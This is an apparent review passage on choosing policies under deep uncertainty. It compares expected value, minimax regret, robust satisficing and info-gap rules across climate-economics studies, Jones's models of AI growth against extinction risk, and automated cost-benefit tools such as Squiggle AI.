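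### A proposed rule for extreme risks

Phillips-Robins proposed amending the 2003 circular to tell agencies to apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks and support it with a detailed qualitative argument. He rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative. In one of his examples, a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term problem. A regulator who tries to avoid the worst case would have to reject the drug. Break-even analysis gives a more sensible answer, which is to approve it. If the drug would save 5,000 lives and the hidden problem would kill a million people, the break-even probability is 0.5%, which is 500 times the experts' estimate.

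He also considers deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept" for policymakers. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that nobody can decline to make decisions, so even a policymaker who does nothing about a danger is making an implicit bet.

Sunstein's objection to inferring probabilities from choices applies here, because a refusal does not help the regulator decide whether her probability estimate should be above or below 1%. Phillips-Robins is more persuasive when he argues, as Sunstein does, that limiting precaution to plausible threats requires a judgment of probability. He adds that the sensible threshold may differ between a nuclear accident and an escaped pathogen, so supporters of precaution end up comparing probabilities with consequences.

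The argument in words is partly meant to guard against fanatical results. He points out that on some plausible statistical models, a larger claimed effect should lower a policy's expected value, because very large claims are more likely to come from a mistake in the evaluation. Under the companion principles he drafted, agencies still should not ignore a risk merely because its probability is below some arbitrary level.

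### Robust decision making

Break-even analysis works on one unknown at a time, and robust decision making extends it to many. *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) describes ordinary cost-benefit analysis as a process in which people must agree on assumptions before they can rank the options. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for the assumptions under which it would fail.

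His main example is the Port of Los Angeles, which upgrades each container terminal every few decades. During an upgrade, the port can protect a terminal against roughly another metre of sea level rise for about 1% of the upgrade's cost. Adding that protection at any other time costs much more. Lempert and two climate scientists, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller, studied whether it was worth buying.

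1. They set out the decision. Protecting a terminal passes the test if it costs less than the expected cost of having to replace the terminal early because of flooding.
2. They generated 500 possible futures. Each was a different combination of five deeply uncertain quantities, including the speed of any sudden rise in sea level, the severity of storms and the lifetime of the terminal. They used ordinary probabilities for the well-understood part of sea level rise.
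3. They calculated the result in every future, then used a statistical search to find what the successful cases had in common. Protection paid off in about a third of the 500 futures, and in a few of them it saved up to 20 times its cost. The successful futures mostly combined a rapid rise in sea level (about two metres by 2100), stormier seas and a terminal that stayed in use for at least 50 years.
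4. They calculated how likely this combination had to be for protection to be worth buying, which was about 7%, and only then compared the figure with the scientific evidence.

Two expert assessments put the probability of the sea level condition at 14% to 16%. For the overall probability to reach 7%, the other two conditions would need a joint probability of about 44% to 50%. (Lempert gives roughly 67%, which does not follow from his other figures.) The port had never kept a terminal for 50 years, and existing studies gave little support for such a large increase in storms. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected. One of three other facilities might have passed the test.

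The order of the steps was helpful because port staff could look at how their terminals might fail before being asked how likely that was. But the 7% threshold still depends on assumptions, because the researchers weighted futures equally within each of two groups, those that met the three conditions and those that did not. A different spread of futures could have produced a different threshold. For the same reason, success in a third of the futures does not mean a one-in-three chance of success.

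Analysts can also use the conditions of failure to redesign the plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a water agency in southern California whose long-range plan exceeded its cost target in about 120 of 200 futures. The plan failed only when less rain fell, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change had a larger effect on imported water. When the agency kept the same near-term actions but added a check every five years, with corrections if supply fell behind demand, failures dropped to about 30. The plan it finally chose, which also brought forward some recycling and water storage, failed in 25.

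The licence fails badly only under the 10% model, so the regulator could look for a condition that reduces the loss there. Suppose compulsory monitoring would cost $4bn and prevent nine out of ten catastrophes. The expected net benefit becomes 6 − 100*p*, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 6%. The monitored licence passes under the arithmetic mean and minimax regret, and fails only under maximin, where its worst result is −$4bn instead of −$90bn. People who disagree about the models and the rules could agree on this version much more easily. They would still have to believe that the monitoring works if the 10% model is right, which is the case where they know least about the technology.

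Sometimes the disagreement comes from an assumption that nobody had examined, and no redesign is needed. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether its terrorism insurance programme saved taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40bn and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later choose to compensate. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to predict the second, so they assumed it would be zero and concluded that the programme cost money. RAND found that almost any other figure reversed that conclusion, though this is RAND's account of its own success.

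Lempert acknowledges that the method requires more computing and often more complete models than a standard analysis. It also suits some institutions better than others. A water agency with wide discretion can discuss trade-offs with its customers, whereas experts who exercise authority delegated by elected officials may want a single best estimate because it limits their discretion. Users of automated recommendations usually want a single answer too. In an experiment that Lempert cites, people preferred a display of each option's results across the whole range of probabilities to a ranking based on a best estimate, but their preference does not show that the display led to better choices.

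### Robust satisficing

Once the possible futures are laid out, someone still has to choose an option. Researchers in this field usually recommend *robust satisficing*, which means preferring the option that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures or probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examined whether this rule is defensible. They judged it by its reasoning because they thought a practical track record was unavailable, given that the methods are new and the decisions play out over decades.

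The rule works like a vote. Each admissible probability distribution counts as one vote for every option whose expected result under it is good enough, and the option with the most votes wins. Its appeal is that no single extreme distribution can decide the outcome. Under maximin or α-maxmin, by contrast, two policies with equal best and worst cases are tied, even if one does much better under all the moderate distributions.

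In the licence example, the verdict depends on the threshold for an acceptable result. If any result no worse than a loss of $1bn is acceptable, refusing gets five votes and licensing gets four, so the regulator refuses. If the result must be a gain of at least $5bn, licensing gets three votes and refusing gets none. In robust decision making, decision-makers set this threshold themselves, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in its literature about how to do so.

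A related rule, Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, lets each voter support only its favourite option. With two options and one uncertain probability, this amounts to comparing the median with the break-even point. With more options, similar ones can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone then splits it into two versions with different subsidies, each gets 30% and the tax alone wins. Approval voting avoids this, because a voter who likes one version will usually approve of both.

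This protection works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. Work on robust decision making usually defines an acceptable result as one with small regret, and regret depends on the other options available. Adding an option can then make the previous winner lose, as it can under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, especially for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable had become unavoidable, regret would be zero, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

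A careless version of the rule also allows the regulator to choose a climate policy that meets its targets in enough futures to qualify, even when another policy does better in every future. The regulator can avoid this by treating robustness as a minimum requirement and ruling out dominated options separately.

The most fundamental problem is that an analyst can't say an option is acceptable under "more" probabilities without some way of measuring how many there are, and this measure looks very much like a probability distribution over probabilities. If the regulator counts her five models equally because each is equally likely to be the right one, she is committed to their mean, 2.2%, but a majority vote among them leads her to act as if the probability were 0.1%.

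Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if no member of the set is the uniquely correct probability, counting members is not the same as assigning probabilities to them. But researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails in most applications, because they count futures instead of probabilities, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad leave the question open and add that even if approval voting is better than plurality voting, another method that needs no threshold might be better than both.

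### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap decision theory*, a separate form of robust satisficing, for engineering problems with very poor data. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each option, she widens the range around the estimate until the option might fail to deliver that result. The option that tolerates the widest range is the most robust.

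Suppose the regulator's best estimate is the median, 0.1%, and she widens the range by the same factor in both directions. If she requires a gain of at least $1bn, licensing is acceptable up to a probability of 0.9%, so her estimate can be too low by a factor of nine. Refusing gains nothing, so it never meets the requirement. If she requires only that she not lose money, licensing is acceptable even if her estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but refusing is acceptable however wrong the estimate is, so she refuses. She would do the same if all five models gave a probability of 0.001%. Info-gap theory can therefore reject an option that is better under every model, and its choice between a safe option and a risky one can depend entirely on whether a gain of zero meets the requirement.

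The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, argues that it is a version of maximin applied near the starting estimate, and that this is a poor place to search when the estimate is admittedly unreliable. In the calculation above, the regulator stops once the range reaches 1% and never examines the 10% model. Starting from 0.01% instead of 0.1% would also make the licence appear about ten times as robust. Ben-Haim defends the method by arguing that maximin requires a known worst case, while his method lets the range grow without one. The regulator learns how wrong her estimate can be before the licence fails, but she still has to judge whether it could be that wrong.

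### Learning first

The regulator may not have to decide today. Suppose she gives the five models equal weights and follows expected value. Without further evidence she refuses and gets nothing. If she could find out which model is right before deciding, she would grant the licence under the three most optimistic models and lose nothing under the other two. The average result would be

(9.99 + 9.9 + 9 + 0 + 0)/5 ≈ $5.8bn

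This is the *value of information*, the most she should pay for a study that identified the true model. The whole $5.8bn comes from finding out whether the 10% model is right. If she could rule it out, she would grant the licence whichever of the other four was true, so a study that only distinguished 0.001% from 0.1% would be worth nothing to her. Lempert counts ranking uncertainties this way among the advantages of working backwards from thresholds, because it directs research to those that could change the decision.

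Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives a warning 90% of the time if the 10% model is right and 20% of the time if it is not. The regulator would refuse after a warning and license otherwise, and the test would be worth about $2.8bn, roughly half as much as a perfect test. But there may be no affordable test. A few more years without an accident would barely help distinguish the models, and an experiment that could reveal the danger directly might cause an accident.

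Waiting postpones the benefit, and it can be dangerous if the technology would protect people from another hazard. Suppose the regulator expects a study to identify the true model, but another hazard threatens a loss of $1,000bn during the study, and only an immediate licence would remove it. Waiting avoids a 20% chance of granting a licence worth −$90bn, which saves $18bn in expectation, so licensing at once is better if the chance of the other disaster during the study is above 1.8%. If she gives the 10% model a weight of 5% instead of 20%, waiting saves only $4.5bn, and the threshold falls to 0.45%. The disputed weight therefore affects how long she should study as well as what she should decide.

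Delay is also risky when a cheap opportunity is about to close. If the port waits for better sea-level forecasts, it may miss the upgrade and have to pay far more for the same protection. Similarly, if developers elsewhere go ahead while a regulator waits, people may come to depend on the technology before she can attach conditions to it. An adaptive plan like the water agency's, with regular checks and corrections, can make waiting less risky when trouble builds up slowly, but it helps much less against a catastrophe that gives no warning.

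## Studies that compare the rules on real policy questions

The five estimates in the licence example lie on both sides of the break-even probability, so changing the decision rule can easily reverse the verdict. The best evidence on whether this happens with real policies comes from climate economics, where researchers have applied different rules to the same set of models. Economists who study AI and spending on catastrophes have mostly kept to expected utility and varied the assumptions.

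### Faster emission cuts under minimax regret

Climate economists compare policies with *integrated assessment models* such as DICE, which link the economy to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to economic damage. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 such models by combining published components:

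- five projections of population, economic growth and emissions
- two models of how emissions warm the climate
- two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, which differ in whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100
- five damage functions

For each model, they averaged over the uncertain parameters to find the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then calculated the regret of each of the 100 paths under each of the 100 models.

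The path with the smallest maximum regret brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. The path with the highest average welfare, with every model weighted equally, reaches zero nearly thirty years later. Emissions fall under both rules, and the speed differs little at first because most of the 100 paths involve rapid cuts until 2030 and diverge only afterwards. This early agreement may be partly due to a limit the researchers placed on how much emissions can fall each year.

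The minimax-regret path also avoids the most extreme warming. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of paths and models, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. Each of these peaks is an average over a model's uncertain parameters, so actual warming could be higher.

Minimax regret favours fast cuts because emitting too much leads to much more regret than emitting too little. When a path overshoots the best level of emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret is about four times as high as when it undershoots by the same amount, and the highest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from a damage function published by Marshall Burke and colleagues in 2015, in which warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up year after year. This function appears in 20 of the 100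 models, so an equal-weight average gives it a fifth of the weight, while under minimax regret it can decide the outcome by itself.

Rennels and colleagues also had to cap that function's gains at 500% of normal output. As published, it predicts that warming will help cold countries, and over several centuries the gains for Mongolia, Iceland and Finland reach thousands of times their normal output. The function itself limits losses to 100%.

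### Was it really the rule?

The thirty-year difference seems to show the effect of changing the rule, but another result from the same study makes this doubtful. The researchers also looked for the path with the lowest *average* regret, and it reaches zero emissions in 2050 as well. For a path *x*,

average regret of *x* = average of the best achievable welfare − average welfare of *x*

where both averages run over the 100 models. The first term is the same for every path, so the path with the lowest average regret must also be the one with the highest average welfare. Minimising average regret is therefore the same rule as maximising equal-weight welfare. Yet one calculation gives 2050 and the other a date nearly thirty years later.

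The researchers minimized average regret over only the 100 paths that were each optimal under one model, but they maximized average welfare over all feasible paths. Much of the apparent effect of the rule could therefore come from the difference in available paths. Minimax regret might have given a different date too if they had applied it to every feasible path. Comparing dates of zero emissions may also exaggerate how much the chosen paths differ, since two paths with similar emissions for most of the century could reach zero decades apart.

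There is still a case for faster cuts, because these models do show an asymmetry in regret and the main findings also held at a higher discount rate. But Rennels and colleagues did not include uncertain tipping points as a separate source of disagreement, and their policies cannot change as people learn. They also report having few alternative models of the cost of cutting emissions. This matters because a cautious rule can respond only to dangers that are included in the set of models.

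### Six climate models and seven discount rates

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed using minimax regret to choose a climate policy without weighting the forecasts of different climate models. They used six models, which predict between 1.57°C and 2.44°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted, and compared six policies, each optimal under one of the models. Dominitz and Manski point out that nothing justifies assuming that any of the six models is correct.

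The same three researchers, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, then added a disagreement about values in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), which combined the six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year. The discount rate depends partly on a forecast of economic growth and partly on an ethical judgment about how much future people's welfare should count. For the ethical part alone, Nordhaus had used 3% a year, while the economist Nicholas Stern had used 0.1% and recommended much faster emissions cuts.

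The study's 42 combinations of climate model and discount rate each have an optimal policy. The researchers compared these policies, along with a policy of doing nothing, under nine combinations of assumptions about abatement costs and climate damage. In all nine, the minimax-regret policy was optimal for a 2% discount rate and one of the three models that predict the most warming. In seven of the nine, this policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most pessimistic climate model was correct. The two exceptions had the highest abatement costs.

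DeCanio and colleagues regard this as a new reason to use a discount rate of about 2%, but their figures suggest that the result depends heavily on the lowest rate they included. The table gives the total cost of climate change, including the cost of cutting emissions, as a share of the present value of all future output. It uses middle values for costs and damage and one of the six climate models.

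| Discount rate | Cost under the best policy | Cost of doing nothing | Regret from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 0.28 points |
| 1% | 3.51% | 42.02% | 38.51 points |

The regret from doing nothing is almost 140 times as high at 1% as at 5%. Someone who thinks 1% is right can therefore have a large influence on the minimax-regret policy, while someone who prefers 5% has very little. The researchers' optimisation problem has no solution at a rate of zero, so they made 1% the lowest rate as an approximation. If they had started at 3%, the rule could not have selected a policy designed for 2%.

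They also suggest that minimax regret could help build consensus, because it limits how far the chosen policy falls short by anyone's standards. This is an attractive way to treat an ethical disagreement, and Lempert and colleagues include disagreements about values in their definition of deep uncertainty. But people who prefer high discount rates may not see the policy as a compromise if their objections hardly affect the outcome. Equal weights would not have solved this problem, since the lowest rates would also dominate an average of these costs.

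The study compares discount rates and models under one rule, so it cannot show how much the choice of rule matters. All 42 optimal policies include some emission cuts.

### Allowing for the possibility that every model is wrong

Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, changed the rule while keeping the problem fixed. They made ten models by combining each of five integrated assessment models with two damage functions. Warming reduces output in the year it happens under one damage function and slows growth under the other, as in Burke and colleagues' function.

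In the study, the policymaker chooses a carbon budget, which is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people may emit over a period. The options range from 750 to 2,000 billion tonnes, and the budget must be met by 2100. The policymaker also chooses how far emissions may temporarily exceed the budget, up to 200 billion tonnes. This overshoot must later be removed from the air.

The researchers compared expected utility, maximin expected utility and a newer rule for a policymaker who fears that none of the ten models is right. Like Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, the newer rule uses a penalised search for damaging probabilities, but it starts from ten models instead of one. The rule is more cautious than maximin expected utility unless the policymaker's fear falls to zero, in which case the two rules are the same.

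Policymakers who took this possibility into account chose stricter carbon budgets and allowed less overshoot. Every option in the study limited emissions, so the recommendation could not have switched to leaving them unlimited. The researchers used a 3% discount rate because the trade-off between the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming was sharpest at that rate. That makes sense for studying the rules, but the rules may disagree less at other rates.

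This result and the one from Rennels and colleagues both rely on model sets that include damage that slows growth, so they are not independent evidence for caution. In the study by Ghirri and colleagues, overshoot hardly affects damage under the first type of function but adds substantially to it under the growth type. Economists still disagree about which type is right, so better evidence could change the policy recommended under several rules at once.

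### When caution leads to smaller cuts

Cai and Sanstad (2014), in *Model Uncertainty and Energy Technology Policy*, found a case in which cautious rules favour smaller emission cuts. They studied a disagreement about technology rather than climate damage. In some economic models, clean technology improves at its own pace, while in others it also improves with use, so cutting emissions today makes later cuts cheaper. They represented the strength of this learning effect as an unknown number between 0 (none) and 1 (full strength).

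They calculated the best path of emission cuts over almost 500 years under several rules. For expected cost, they treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. When even the full-strength effect was weak, minimax regret and expected cost gave almost identical paths. When they made the effect ten or a hundred times stronger, minimax regret led to smaller cuts than expected cost did. Minimising the worst possible cost led to the smallest cuts, because in the worst case clean technology never gets the extra boost.

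A simplified example shows why cautious rules can lead to either larger or smaller emissions cuts. Suppose that cutting a share *a* of emissions costs ½*ka*² and leaves damage of *b*(1 − *a*). The sum of cost and damage is lowest when *a* = *b*/*k*. Each row compares two equally credible models. In the first row, *k* is 10 and *b* is either 2 or 6. In the second row, *b* is 4 and *k* is either 5 or 20.

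| What the models dispute | Cut under equal weights | Cut under the worst-case rule | Cut under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from emissions | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Cost of cutting them | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Planning for the worst case means larger emissions cuts if the damage is in dispute, because the worst case is then severe damage, and smaller cuts if the cost of cutting emissions is in dispute. Minimax regret can give larger or smaller cuts than equal weights. When the cost is in dispute, it gives larger cuts in this example, whereas Cai and Sanstad found smaller ones. A likely reason is that their equal-weight calculation included many intermediate values at which the learning effect was already strong, while minimax regret depends mainly on the extremes.

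In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni (2017) found that the effect of aversion to model uncertainty depends mainly on how the models' disagreement changes as emissions fall. Suppose two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 10% without emission cuts, and at 1% and 5% with them. The cuts halve both the average risk and the disagreement, so someone who dislikes disagreement has an extra reason to make them. Now suppose both experts put the chance at 6% without cuts, but still at 1% and 5% with them. The average risk again falls from 6% to 3%, but the cuts create disagreement, so the same person values them less than in the first case. Using experts' estimates of real climate catastrophes, Berger and colleagues concluded that model uncertainty justifies more mitigation overall.

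Before choosing any rule, a regulator could use this result by comparing the spread of the estimates with and without a policy. The comparison would give her a good idea of whether a dislike of disagreement among the estimates would favour the policy or count against it.

### Changing the models can matter more than changing the rule

Cai reviews a study in which five climate tipping points, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, can make one another more likely. Including them raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. In a model of the Greenland ice sheet alone, its collapse added little to the total cost of climate change. A program that examined one tipping point at a time could therefore miss most of the effect, whichever decision rule it applied.

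In another group of models in the review, the social cost of carbon drops abruptly after a tipping point, even though most of the damage is still to come. It is higher beforehand because cutting emissions might prevent or delay the tipping point, and that reason disappears once the tipping point has happened.

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020) studied how much different kinds of uncertainty contribute to the social cost of carbon. As Cai explains, they distinguished risk within a model, ambiguity between models, and the chance that the models are misspecified. Separating these contributions is useful because a policymaker can't tell from a single total whether a high carbon price comes from the expected damage or from caution about the models.

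Computational choices can matter too. Few users of an automated recommendation would think to ask about its time steps, but according to Cai, solving DICE in ten-year steps instead of annual ones can raise the best carbon tax by up to about 50%.

### AI growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how long society should use a technology that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In the main example in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. If *T* is the number of years of use, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the annual risk, the aim is to maximise

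exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀exp(*gT*))

where *c*₀ is consumption today and *u* is the utility of being alive with a given level of consumption. The first factor is the chance of surviving. Society should continue while the gain from another year of growth exceeds the expected loss of life, and stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g*/*δ*

Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today. It rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while being alive matters just as much. With *g* at 10% and *δ* at 1%, society should stop when the left-hand side reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *η*, the measure of risk aversion used in the dismal theorem.

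| Risk aversion, *η* | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

Raising *η* from 1 to 3 shortens the period for which society should use AI from 40 years to less than three. Raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% means society should never start, because the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below 6. The break-even annual risk is 10%/6, or about 1.67%, whatever the value of *η*. This is about 15% over a decade, which is within the range of expert estimates.

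If the risk is in dispute, *η* can also determine the sign. Suppose the five probabilities in the licence example were annual risks, with equal weights, and nobody could learn which was right. At an *η* of 1, forty years of use would score about 7.3, compared with 6 for never starting. At an *η* of 2, never starting would be better than any period of use. This is because utility grows without limit as consumption rises when *η* is 1, but has an upper limit when *η* is 2. Immense wealth in the futures where AI turns out to be safe can therefore make up for a high chance of extinction in the others only if *η* is low.

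Jones also considers the possibility that AI helps people live longer. This can justify a much higher risk even if *η* is high, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, and could live another 80 if AI goes well, gains years on average as long as the chance of survival is above 50%. These calculations count only people alive today, and someone who also cared about future generations would accept less risk of extinction.

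After studying the use of AI, Jones examined spending on its safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10m per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

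For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300bn, or roughly $900 for each of about 340 million people. At $10m per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points. If the total risk were only 0.001%, the lowest estimate in the licence example, the spending would fail even if it eliminated the risk. If the risk were 1%, removing a hundredth of it would be enough. Disagreement about the size of the risk, or about whether safety spending works, can therefore reverse this verdict too.

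The signs in a cost-benefit analysis of an AI regulation are the reverse of those for a licence. Reducing the dangers of AI counts as a benefit, and any slowing of innovation counts as a cost. As with the licence, a cautious rule could favour either regulating or not regulating if AI might also prevent some other disaster.

In the United States, the analysis often has less influence on the result than this suggests. Agencies sometimes write it after they have chosen a regulation, and many analyses contain few figures that could show whether a stricter or weaker version would be better. Courts can strike down an arbitrary analysis, but they usually ask whether the agency gave a reason for its choices, not whether those choices were the best ones. A regulation on advanced AI would therefore be unlikely to fail just because its benefits were hard to quantify. Political support would probably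 matter more than the decision rule, although a White House that wanted less regulation could use a weak analysis as grounds to block the regulation.

### Public spending and charity

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to several global dangers in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They proposed measures that they expected to cost the US government less than $400bn over a decade and to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, a benefit of $3,400bn at $10m per life. The measures would break even at a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points, so they would pass a cost-benefit test even if they were only an eighth as effective as Shulman and Thornley expected.

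The calculation counts only Americans alive today. Including people in other countries or future generations would make the benefit far larger, but it would not change the recommendation to spend the money. Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on the narrower calculation, because giving full weight to every possible future life would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept. People who disagree about the value of the distant future can therefore support the same measures if they agree that the measures reduce risk by more than the break-even amount.

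Donors face a similar question when they choose between causes. Suppose one donation would certainly save 100 people from malaria, and another of the same size would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by 0.002 percentage points, which saves 200 lives in expectation. A donor who follows expected value chooses the second. Donors who describe themselves as risk-averse could disagree. One who strongly dislikes the thought of achieving nothing chooses the first, because the second has a 99.998% chance of making no difference. Another who mainly wants to avoid terrible outcomes for the world has an extra reason to choose the second.

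Laura Duffy's *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* (2023) compares real causes under these attitudes. How well work against existential risk did depended on which kind of risk aversion she applied. Campaigns to free hens from cages did better than malaria nets under almost every kind, given her assumptions about how much chickens can suffer. A donor's level of risk tolerance alone would not give an automated system enough information to rank these causes.

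### Where the sign changed and where it did not

The table includes changes of assumptions as well as changes of rule, because the effects are easy to confuse.

| Effect | Study or example | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Jones's model | Annual extinction risk, from 1% to 2% | From using AI for a time to never starting |
| Reversal | Jones's model with five disputed risks | *η*, from 1 to 2 | From using AI for decades to never starting |
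| Reversal | The two donations | Rule, from expected value to aversion to achieving nothing | From preventing catastrophe to preventing malaria |
| Change of size | Rennels and colleagues | Rule and range of options | Zero emissions nearly thirty years earlier |
| Change of size | Ghirri and colleagues | Rule, to allow for all the models being wrong | Stricter carbon budget, less overshoot |
| Change of size | Cai and Sanstad, strong learning | Rule, from expected cost to minimax regret | Smaller emission cuts |
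| Agreement | Cai and Sanstad, weak learning | Rule, from expected cost to minimax regret | Almost identical cuts |
| Agreement | DeCanio and colleagues | Costs and damage, in nine combinations | A policy designed for a 2% discount rate every time |
| Agreement | Shulman and Thornley | Counting future generations | Still worth spending the money |

None of the climate studies produced a reversal. Some emission cuts were worthwhile under every model, so every rule that respects unanimity would have recommended cutting, and the rules could differ only on how much and how fast. In Jones's model, by contrast, credible estimates of the annual risk lie on both sides of 1.67%. The case of the two donations differs from both because the donor knows the probabilities, and the reversal comes entirely from her attitude to risk.

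The effect of a more cautious rule also depends on the form of the question. A government that sets a path for total emissions can respond by moving a target date, but an official deciding on a single project can only approve or reject it. A gas-fired power station that opens in 2040 and runs for thirty years might be acceptable if emissions have to reach zero in the late 2070s, but not if they have to reach zero in 2050. When a program assesses one project at a time, a change in the target date can therefore reverse its recommendation.

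## Building a rule into an automated system

Software already does some of the work that the regulator in the licence example would do by hand. It can write a cost-benefit model, look up the inputs, predict who gains and loses, or draft a regulation. Nobody designed these tools for catastrophes, but they show how many choices a developer makes on the user's behalf.

### Existing tools

Squiggle AI comes closest to a general cost-benefit program. A user types a question, and a language model writes the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language in which a quantity can be a range of values. A run usually takes between 20 seconds and three minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.35. When its makers described the tool, it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and did no web searches, so the model made up its own estimates unless the user supplied data. The makers had no quantitative measure of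 accuracy. They warned that results were often highly overconfident, left out important considerations and differed from run to run. They advised users to generate two to four models for each question.

One of the makers tried the system on the European rule that bottle caps must stay attached to their bottles. With background data supplied, the runs put the cost at about €5.1bn and the benefit at 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life, each worth €50,000 to €150,000. The benefit was therefore worth at most €0.45bn, and the rule easily failed the cost-benefit test. But the language model had guessed the benefit directly instead of modelling it. Although the range spanned a factor of 100, the maker thought it wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life, which may be the main benefit.

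Health economists have run more formal tests. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, Ganna, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs for an existing model of depression treatment. Two reviewers gave ChatGPT and Claude 10 points out of 12 and Gemini 9. The models lost points mainly because they reported uncertainty incompletely and gave citations that were hard to trace, not because the values were wrong. Incomplete reporting of uncertainty is a minor fault when the disease is well studied, but it would be a serious one for a disputed catastrophe, where the uncertainty is the most important part of the input.

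Other software changes the model's structure as well as its inputs. In *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues built a pipeline that rewrote two published health models in more than 100 ways, ran each version and checked whether the result was plausible. Two health economists judged the work "highly accurate", though the published summary gives no error rate. This method can help show whether a recommendation holds when the model changes. However, a human expert had listed the alternatives and supplied the survival data for the plausibility check, and no such data exist for an unprecedented catastrophe.

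Estimates of what regulations cost are harder to check. In March 2025, Rinehart asked three language models to play a compliance officer at a company facing new reporting rules for advanced AI (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025). ChatGPT estimated 280 hours of work in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The official figure was 333 hours. Rinehart took his results, which also covered two Californian rules, as a sign that official estimates are too low. But nobody knows the true figure, and the highest model estimate was about four times the lowest. The official figure also depends heavily on how many companies the rule covers. It comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the most that the agency expected, and with five companies it would be 1,000 hours each.

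Russia's economy ministry is piloting a system that lists a draft regulation's requirements and estimates their cost in 30 to 40 seconds, according to Kommersant's *ИИ берет издержки на себя*. The ministry sends the results to the officials drafting the regulation, who are supposed to check them. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) cites a ProPublica report in which the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "good enough" would do. Neither article gives accuracy figures.

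*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether software can predict the effects of a policy. It contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI, and people recorded the outcomes of 679 cases. A language model given only the bill scored 0.80 at predicting whether it would pass, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89, but a simple statistical rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. The best method without extra training scored 0.77, on a different scale, at predicting whether each affected group would gain or lose. The benchmark doesn't score predictions of how large a gain or loss would be, which a cost-benefit analysis needs.

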